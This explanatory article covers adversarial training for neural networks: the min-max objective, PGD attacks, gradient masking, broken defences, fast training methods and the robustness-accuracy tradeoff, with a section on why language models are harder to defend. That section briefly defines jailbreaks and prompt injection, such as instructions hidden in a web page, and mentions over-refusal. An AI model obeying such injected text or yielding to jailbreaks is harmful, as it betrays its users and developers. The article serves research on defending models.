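# Adversarial training as a defence for neural networks, and why it is costly and incomplete for language models

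## What adversarial training is

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resistant to inputs designed to mislead them. Developers attack the model during training and teach it the right response to each attack. The method was first developed mainly for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture, after researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make these programs fail. It became the standard defence in that field. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were harder to defend this way because attacks on them take longer to find and come in forms that are difficult to list in advance. For several years, their developers relied on searching for failures and patching them. In 2026, large training runs that set an attacking model against a defending one made adversarial training more practical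 for language models.

### Neural networks and how to mislead them

Image classifiers and language models are both neural networks. A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each label. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input x with its correct answer y. A loss function measures the network's error on an example as a single number. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

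To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then takes one gradient step by moving every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process on batch after batch of examples until the average loss stops falling. The resulting network does well on inputs like the training examples, but the procedure does not limit the loss on inputs that rarely occur among them.

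An attacker can use the same calculation to raise the loss, by holding the weights fixed and using the gradient with respect to the pixels to decide which way to nudge each one. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model fail. In image work, it is usually an ordinary picture plus a change too small for a person to notice. The online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes a small network for reading handwritten digits that misread about 1% of ordinary test images. It misread 71% when an attack could shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack, was 29%.

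Any such figure depends on who is attacking. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, but defenders still test against white-box attacks because they are the worst case and because secrecy protects a system less than one might expect. Black-box attacks on classifiers now typically need fewer than a thousand queries, and an attack built on a substitute model often works on the real target.

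### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is all the network's weights, (x, y) is an example with its correct answer, and E is the average over D, the distribution that the examples come from. A change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. L is the network's loss on the changed input, measured against the original answer. The inner maximisation is the attack step, which finds the allowed change with the largest loss for each example. The outer minimisation is the training step, which chooses the weights that make the average of those worst-case losses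 as small as possible.

For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The picture still looks the same to a person, so the original label is still correct.

The maximum lies inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second. The defender chooses the weights, and the attacker, who can see them, fits the attack to them. This makes the objective hard to meet, but it also makes success valuable. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no allowed change to that example fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one.

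Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a network of useful size. If an attack program finds a change with high loss, the true maximum is at least that high, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no such change exists. Other methods can prove an upper bound on the maximum, but according to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, training on attacks works better in practice, both on ordinary inputs and against the best attacks available.

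### One round of the loop

A training program optimizes the objective in short rounds, each using a small batch of examples, such as a hundred pictures. For each picture, it freezes the weights and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. For images, this search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps within the size limit. The program then pairs each altered picture with the original's label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It discards the altered pictures and moves on to the next batch. It must repeat the search each time because the change that was worst under the old weights may be harmless under the new ones.

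A training step that lowers the loss at one attacked input might raise it at another, leaving the maximum no lower. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, addresses this concern for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, because they have kinks and the search only comes near the maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss under attack fall consistently during training. According to the tutorial, training works better in practice as the search gets closer to the true maximum, so a weak attack also makes the training step less effective.

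On the digit network, ten passes of adversarial training over the data cut the error under attack from 71% to 2.8%. The error on clean images also fell slightly, which the tutorial treats as peculiar to the digit data. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can use in calculations. Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then adapt the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring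 system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

Those later stages also teach the model to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise, such as a line hidden in a web page that the model reads during a task. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal.

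The min-max objective carries over to language models in principle. The input x becomes a prompt, y becomes an acceptable response, and δ becomes any rewording or addition the attacker may make. But the attack step can't follow the gradient directly, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, and the gradient usually points somewhere between tokens. A continuous attack avoids this problem by altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model instead of the words. No user could type the result, so how much training on such attacks helps against prompts that people do type is an open question.

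Work on language models also uses a different measure, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. This rate depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. If an attack works on 5% of independent attempts and the attacker gets ten attempts at the same goal, it will succeed in about 40% of scenarios.

### Neighbouring methods

Adversarial training is easily confused with generative adversarial networks because the names are similar. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training a generator, which makes artificial images from random noise, against a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real. This too is a min-max problem, since the generator's training lowers the same quantity that the discriminator's training raises. But its aim is a generator whose images match the real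 data so well that the discriminator can do no better than give every image a one-half probability of being real. There is no correct answer to preserve under attack and no set of allowed changes to the input. The paper already addressed this confusion, pointing out that adversarial examples come from optimising the input to a classifier and are not a way of training a generative model. Self-play, in which developers train an attacker model and a defender model at the same time, resembles this arrangement more than PGD does, but its purpose is to produce the defender.

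Red-teaming means searching for a model's failures by attacking it. By itself, it is an attack step with no training step. It produces a list of failures, and the developer may respond by adding a filter, delaying a release or doing nothing, but none of these changes the model's weights.

Fine-tuning on a fixed list of old attacks changes the weights, but nobody searches for attacks that fool the new weights. The developer collects known jailbreaks, writes a good response to each and trains on the pairs. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that, for classifiers, adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Testing with the same list will hide this weakness, because networks are extremely good at whatever they have trained on. The attacks on the list are static, meaning they existed before the defence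 did. An adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts against the particular defence, is a much better test.

These boundaries are less clear in practice. A company that red-teams its model, fine-tunes it on the findings, and then red-teams the new version is running the same loop as adversarial training, but each round takes weeks instead of a fraction of a second.

### Four conditions for success

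Adversarial training works well when attacks take little compute to find, when the defender can specify which changes an attacker can make and knows the right answer to each attacked input, and when the attacks used in training resemble those the model will face later. The digit network met all of these conditions, at least within its own threat model.

The time each attack takes matters because adversarial training runs an attack on every example in every pass. The digit experiment made ten passes over 60,000 training images, for a total of 600,000 attacks of 20 gradient steps each. These run quickly on a small network. If each attack instead took a skilled person an hour, all 600,000 would take about 300 working years.

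The maximum in the objective and the guarantee have a definite meaning only if the set S is written down. A limit on pixel changes is easy to state, but it is a stand-in for the set a defender wants to cover, which is every picture that a person would consider much the same. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* acknowledges that this set is extremely hard to characterise. Defining S is even harder for prompts. An attacker may paraphrase, translate, invent a role for the model to play or spread a request over a long conversation, and no obvious formula includes all of these while excluding ordinary use.

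With images, the correct label is already known, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Rewriting a prompt, however, may turn it into a different request, so someone has to judge whether the model should help with the new version, and training teaches the model any error in that judgement. The developer cannot avoid this problem by making refusal the target for every prompt, because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

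Training attacks may not resemble the attacks a network later faces, even when the other conditions hold. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on a one-step attack with a large size limit learned to handle that attack but had no robustness to PGD, although both attacks kept to the same limit. Real attackers' methods may differ much more from the training attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients or any other optimisation.

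## 2013 to 2018: Training image classifiers on worst-case inputs

### The discovery

By 2013, neural networks were the best image classifiers available. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a network could label a picture correctly but mislabel a nearly identical one, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. The team chose a wrong label for each picture and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, for networks that read handwritten digits and for those that recognise photographs. They got AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, to label a random selection of pictures as ostriches. Over 64 pictures, the average change was about 0.0065 of the brightness range, or less than two levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

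Random noise did far less harm than changes chosen by the search. The networks still classified about half of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but they classified none correctly after chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large. The networks were therefore robust to most changes and failed only on those in particular directions, which random testing would almost never find.

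The attacks also worked on networks they were not built for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training images of digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. They built attacks on a network trained on one half, then scaled up the pixel changes to about a tenth of the brightness range. These attacks fooled a similar network trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

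The same paper describes an early form of adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training set. A small digit network trained this way misread under 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for one trained with a standard penalty on large weights. They hoped to improve ordinary accuracy, and these error rates don't measure resistance to attack. Finding each adversarial example required a slow optimisation, which kept such experiments small.

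They could only guess at the cause. One possible cause was that the network's layers amplify small changes. The upper bounds they computed for the amplification in AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to about 800,000, which would allow a tiny change to grow greatly but does not prove that it does. They also suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets scattered among ordinary pictures like the rational numbers among the reals, close to every picture yet so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one.

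### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total score is high or low. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who may move each input by 0.01 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each move adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 together raise it by 1.0. That could easily be enough to change the label, although no single input has moved noticeably.

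In general, if there are n inputs, the average size of a weight is m and the attacker can change each input by up to ε, the score can move by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so noise is much less harmful than an attack. In the example, noise would typically shift the score by only about 0.03.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. If so, an attacker does not need a slow search. One gradient calculation shows which way to push each pixel, and the attacker can push every pixel that way as far as the limit allows:

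$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel. This is the fast gradient sign method, or the one-step attack. For a linear classifier with two labels, it finds the worst allowed change exactly. When each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised the error of one such classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. Under the same limit, a deeper digit network misread 89.4% of attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

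The linear account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. If the direction of a change matters more than its exact end point, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks trained on the same task will be vulnerable to changes in similar directions. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

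Later work complicated this explanation. Standard networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that a picture and its attacked version usually lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more joins along the direction of the one-step attack than along random directions. The review in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes another account, in which networks rely on features that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. It also notes that the theory that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets lost support once researchers found that they form dense regions. The cause remains disputed, but adversarial training needs only an attack that works, and the one-step attack was fast enough to run on every training example.

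### Training on the one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary images and images newly altered by a one-step attack. Its error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81%. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training.

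*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It used a variant of the one-step attack that alters a photograph to raise the probability of the label the network rated least likely. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, an ordinary network classified 29.5% of attacked photographs correctly. The adversarially trained network classified 73.9% correctly, close to its 77.6% on clean photographs.

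This success did not extend to attacks that take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Under a multi-step version of the same attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Both attacks kept to the same limit on how much they could change the input, so the threat model already included the changes that fooled the network.

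Part of the trouble was an effect that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. When they trained a network on the original one-step attack, it classified 88.7% of attacked photographs correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones. The attack's formula contains the true label y, so the pattern it adds to a picture depends on the right answer in a simple, predictable way, and the network had learned to infer the answer from the pattern. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also with a multi-step attack, whose patterns are presumably too varied to recognise. But the network that scored 1.5% had been trained on an attack that did not use the true label, so label leaking cannot be the whole explanation.

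### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that training on the one-step attack can make that attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. The training lowers the loss at the single point the attack reaches. A network can achieve this by having a low loss everywhere within the limit, which is what the developer wants. But its loss surface can instead bend sharply right next to each picture, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the one-step attack lands somewhere harmless. Following the gradient from the picture then no longer leads to the adversarial examples that remain. Researchers call this gradient masking.

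These outcomes both give a low loss, so the training procedure cannot distinguish them. The network's weights determine both how well it classifies and how well the attack step works, so training may lower the loss by making the attack less effective.

Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of masking in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the directions of one-step and multi-step attacks, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient was larger than the ordinary network's but pointed the wrong way.

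Tramèr and colleagues exposed the weakness with a small change to the attack. They moved each picture a short distance at random, to get away from the sharp bend, before taking the gradient step. With the same limit on the total change to the picture, the trained network's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so near the original picture a random direction helped an attacker more than the gradient did. One-step attacks built on an undefended network caused about 36% error on the trained network, more than the 26.6% from attacks that used its own gradients. This should not happen unless the trained network's gradients are misleading, because the attacker had less information.

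Masking develops gradually during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a network trained on small colour photographs altered by the one-step attack. At first, one-step and multi-step attacks raised the network's loss by similar amounts, but by the end of training the amounts differed greatly. With multi-step training, the difference stayed small throughout.

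One remedy, from Tramèr and colleagues, was to add attacks to the training data that were built on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training could not affect. For their larger ImageNet network, the highest error from any transferred attack fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The network also finished first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, where attackers could not see the networks they were attacking. It remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks by someone who had its weights.

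### Training on a stronger attack

Mądry and colleagues instead made the attack step stronger. They used PGD on every training picture, starting from a random point, so that neither a sharp bend near the picture nor a predictable pattern would be enough to defeat it. The training procedure is as follows:

1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct labels, and freeze the network's weights.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the size limit ε.
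3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, computing a new gradient each time.
6. Pair the resulting pictures with their original labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights once to lower the loss.
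7. Discard the attacked pictures and return to step 1 with the next batch.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps and Π is the projection that brings it back inside the allowed set S around the original x. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they took 7 steps of 2 with a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than the limit, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed set and then move along it. The price is one extra gradient calculation for each attack step.

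PGD might still miss the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed set. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. A single run therefore finds a change about as damaging as any PGD is likely to find. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that an isolated higher peak could exist.

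### Why train on the worst case

The training step uses the gradient at the attacked picture and takes no account of how the attack will change once the weights move. Danskin's theorem gives the reason why this can work. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one picture and δ* for the change that produces it. When a single change is the worst, the theorem gives

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{*},\, y)$$

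Suppose the worst change to a picture gives a loss of 2.0 and every other peak in the loss is at 1.5 or below. A small step on the weights lowers the loss at the worst change to 1.9 and raises one of the other peaks to 1.6. The maximum still falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The worst change may shift slightly as the weights move, but for a small enough step this has a negligible effect on the loss. Training on the clean picture or on a weak attack does not reliably lower the maximum, because it may not reduce the loss at the worst change.

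Mądry and colleagues had stated that the gradient at any worst-case change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This can fail when two changes tie for worst, because a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at the other, and the maximum then goes up however small the step is. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), along with a corrected method that improved robustness faster in the early stages of training on CIFAR-10. Yet ordinary PGD training still gave better results on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests less on the theorem than on the steady fall in loss under attack that Mądry and colleagues observed.

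### Larger networks and the results

A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between its labels than an ordinary one. Each picture can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. An ordinary classifier has to put each point on the correct side of its boundaries, while a robust one has to do the same for a whole box around the point, which contains every altered version of the picture that the attacker is allowed to make. A simple boundary that separates the points may cut through many of the boxes.

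Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn to classify images altered by PGD attacks. Their smallest digit network learned to classify clean digits, but when they trained it on PGD attacks, it gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised robust accuracy after PGD training from 43.7% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on ImageNet, where wider networks gained more from one-step training. They had also tried multi-step training without success, and suspected that it required much larger networks.

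For digits, the PGD-trained network got 98.8% of clean images right and 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The same type of network after ordinary training got 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under even the one-step attack. The results for the wide CIFAR-10 network show how much depends on the attack used in training:

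| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on the one-step attack did better on attacked photographs than on clean ones, as happens with label leaking, so it would have seemed nearly perfect to anyone who tested it only with that attack. PGD training somewhat reduced accuracy on clean photographs and still left more than half of the attacked ones misclassified, but this was a large improvement on 3.5% accuracy.

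The digit result probably overstates how well adversarial training works. Digit images are almost purely black and white, so a network can remove most small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust digit network had reduced to a few filters that do roughly this. They had no success when they tried to build these features into a network by hand, but Tramèr and colleagues report that simple rounding gives similarly robust digit networks without any adversarial training. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for colour photographs, so the 45.8% is the better guide to what adversarial training could do at the time.

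### The 2018 test of nine defences

Competing defences cleaned up the picture before classifying it, added randomness, or changed the form of the input. Their designers often reported better robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues, with less computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers who know the network's weights, but none had a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against each defence, keeping to the threat model in its paper.

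Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The masking usually came from the design of the defence, whereas in one-step training it had emerged from the training itself. Some defences included an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others processed the picture differently each time at random, so a gradient computed on one run was unreliable for the next. A few used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Athalye and colleagues got around these problems by replacing the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaging over many random runs, or reformulating the problem to avoid the long chain.

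Six defences failed almost completely, leaving between 0% and 9% of images correctly classified. One of them randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0.0%. A seventh defence, tested only on digits, failed partially and kept 55% accuracy.

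The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. Under attack, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with their own measurement. The other defence was trained partly on multi-step attacks made against an earlier network. It kept only 15% accuracy, even with the limit on the attack half as large, but that was about what its designers had claimed after testing it with a strong attack.

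A defence that masked its gradients could remain weak even when combined with adversarial training. One of the nine defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy after adding adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training alone did better than the combination. The on-off values had weakened the attack the designers used in training, so the network was never trained against strong attacks.

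PGD training earned more trust because its network did not show the usual signs of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list several of these signs, and Mądry and colleagues had checked for all of them. A multi-step attack should do more damage than a one-step attack, and the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under one step to 50.0% under seven and 45.8% under twenty. An attacker with the weights should do better than one without them, and seven-step attacks transferred from a separately trained copy left accuracy at 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for direct attacks. Attacks should also succeed more often when the size limit is larger, and always succeed when there is no limit. These checks do not prove that the network is robust, but Mądry and colleagues had also published their code and invited others to attack their networks, and their claim held up against determined attempts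 to break it.

The lesson soon became part of standard testing. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD, and another uses no gradients, so a defence that only masks its gradients is less likely to pass. Because the settings are fixed, researchers also cannot make their own defence look good by tuning the attack badly, although a fixed set of attacks does not replace an attack adapted to the defence.

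### Why images suited the method

Images came close to meeting all four conditions for adversarial training. Attacks took little compute, because the gradient can be computed directly with respect to the pixels and seven steps were enough for useful training on CIFAR-10. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), comparing images with the much harder case of language models in *Position*, point out that image attackers had a clear goal, to raise the loss, and that automated attacks consistently beat human ones. A training program could therefore generate millions of strong attacks without human involvement.

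The limit on allowed changes could be stated in one line, such as "no pixel may move by more than 8 levels out of 255". Rando and colleagues describe robustness within this limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, since a network that passes the test may still fail on other changes. The limit still gave researchers a common test, and it allowed Athalye and colleagues to show that a claim of robustness was false within the limit it specified.

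When the limit was small, it also kept each picture's original label correct. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier claim of 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Any limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey square, which has no correct label.

The attacks in training also resembled those in testing. A well-known attack with a different loss function reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for PGD. The results were close because every attack in these tests had to stay within the size limit used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training under this kind of constraint gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways, and an attacker outside the laboratory could use those changes.

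## 2018 to 2026: The price and the limits for image classifiers

PGD training had survived the 2018 test of defences, but it was slow, lowered accuracy on clean pictures, and protected only against the kind of change used in training. Within two years, researchers had removed most of the extra computing time, but the lost accuracy and narrow protection proved harder to fix.

### The cost of the attack step

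For each batch, ordinary training runs the pictures forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward through the layers to get the gradient for the weights. An attack step needs the same trip forward and backward, this time to get the gradient for the pixels. An attack of K steps therefore adds K gradient calculations to the one that training needs anyway:

$$\text{cost of one adversarial update} \approx (K+1) \times \text{cost of one ordinary update}$$

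Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give this rule in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, along with timings that roughly agree with it. Training with seven attack steps should take eight times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418, about seven times as long. The multiplier was a serious obstacle for ImageNet, which has larger pictures. One earlier team had trained on 30-step attacks, which took 31 times the normal computation and required 128 graphics processors.

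Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Ordinary training doesn't use the pixel gradient. Their "free" training uses both gradients at once, changing the weights to lower the loss and the pixels to raise it. One pixel step per batch would be a weak attack, so the program trains on the same batch m times in a row and accumulates the pixel changes. It makes m times fewer passes over the data, which keeps the total computation the same as for ordinary training. The attack is slightly out of date at every step because the weights change while it is being built.

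This hardly mattered on CIFAR-10. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the network had 46.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% after seven-step PGD training. On ImageNet, free training on four graphics processors took about two days and gave 43.4% robust accuracy for changes of up to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary network had almost no robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 64.4% after free training. For changes of up to 4, two-step PGD training gave higher robust accuracy than free training, 36.3% against 31.8%, but took about three and a half times as long.

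### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Researchers had given up on the one-step attack because networks trained on it failed against PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) made one-step training work by starting the attack from a random point within the size limit. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, one-step training that started from the original picture gave 0.0% robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack. A random start raised this to 44.0%, and lengthening the step from 8 to 10 raised it to 46.1%. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier trained with a more restricted random start, but it did not produce robustness to full-strength PGD.

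With this method, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. The original PGD training had taken more than 80 hours. Most of that saving did not come from the attack. They also used a smaller network, lower numerical precision and a schedule of weight steps that needs far fewer passes over the data, and these help every kind of training:

| Attack used in training | Original code | With the general speed-ups |
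|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 4,966 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| "Free", m = 8 | 674 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| One step, random start | – | 6.3 minutes |

The one-step attack itself therefore cut training time by a factor of about three. A longer PGD run of 69 minutes reached 50.7% robust accuracy, higher than one-step training achieved. On ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 2, one-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached 43% robust accuracy, but one-step training had lower clean accuracy, at 60.9%.

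One-step training is also fragile. When Wong and colleagues lengthened the step to 16, clean accuracy stayed at 86% but robust accuracy fell back to 0.0%. In this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training pictures. They suggested that such a long step pushes pixels to the edge of the limit, so the network never trains on smaller changes and learns to resist only the largest ones. To catch the failure, they periodically ran PGD on a small batch of training pictures and stopped training when accuracy dropped. Stopping early recovered 40.4% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy had reached only 70.9% by then.

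A random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that, at a limit of 16, one-step training with a random start gave 22.2% robust accuracy, against 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. According to the same paper, the random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average. The attack uses a straight-line approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over short distances. Later methods have delayed the collapse further. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an improved one-step method still fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, at the largest limit tested. With a further correction it kept 3.5%, close to the 4.1% of ten-step PGD training.

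Strong networks still tend to be trained against attacks of a few steps. The four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD, which by the K+1 rule takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Faster training did not recover the accuracy lost on clean pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training with the full training sets reduced clean accuracy, even though it supplies the network with endless difficult examples. It improved clean accuracy only when training data were scarce, mainly on digits. They argued that some loss may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple artificial task.

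In this task, every example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000. Each is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single weak feature is nearly useless. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, a third of the 0.03 signal, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

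An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can change the lean from +0.03 to −0.03, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

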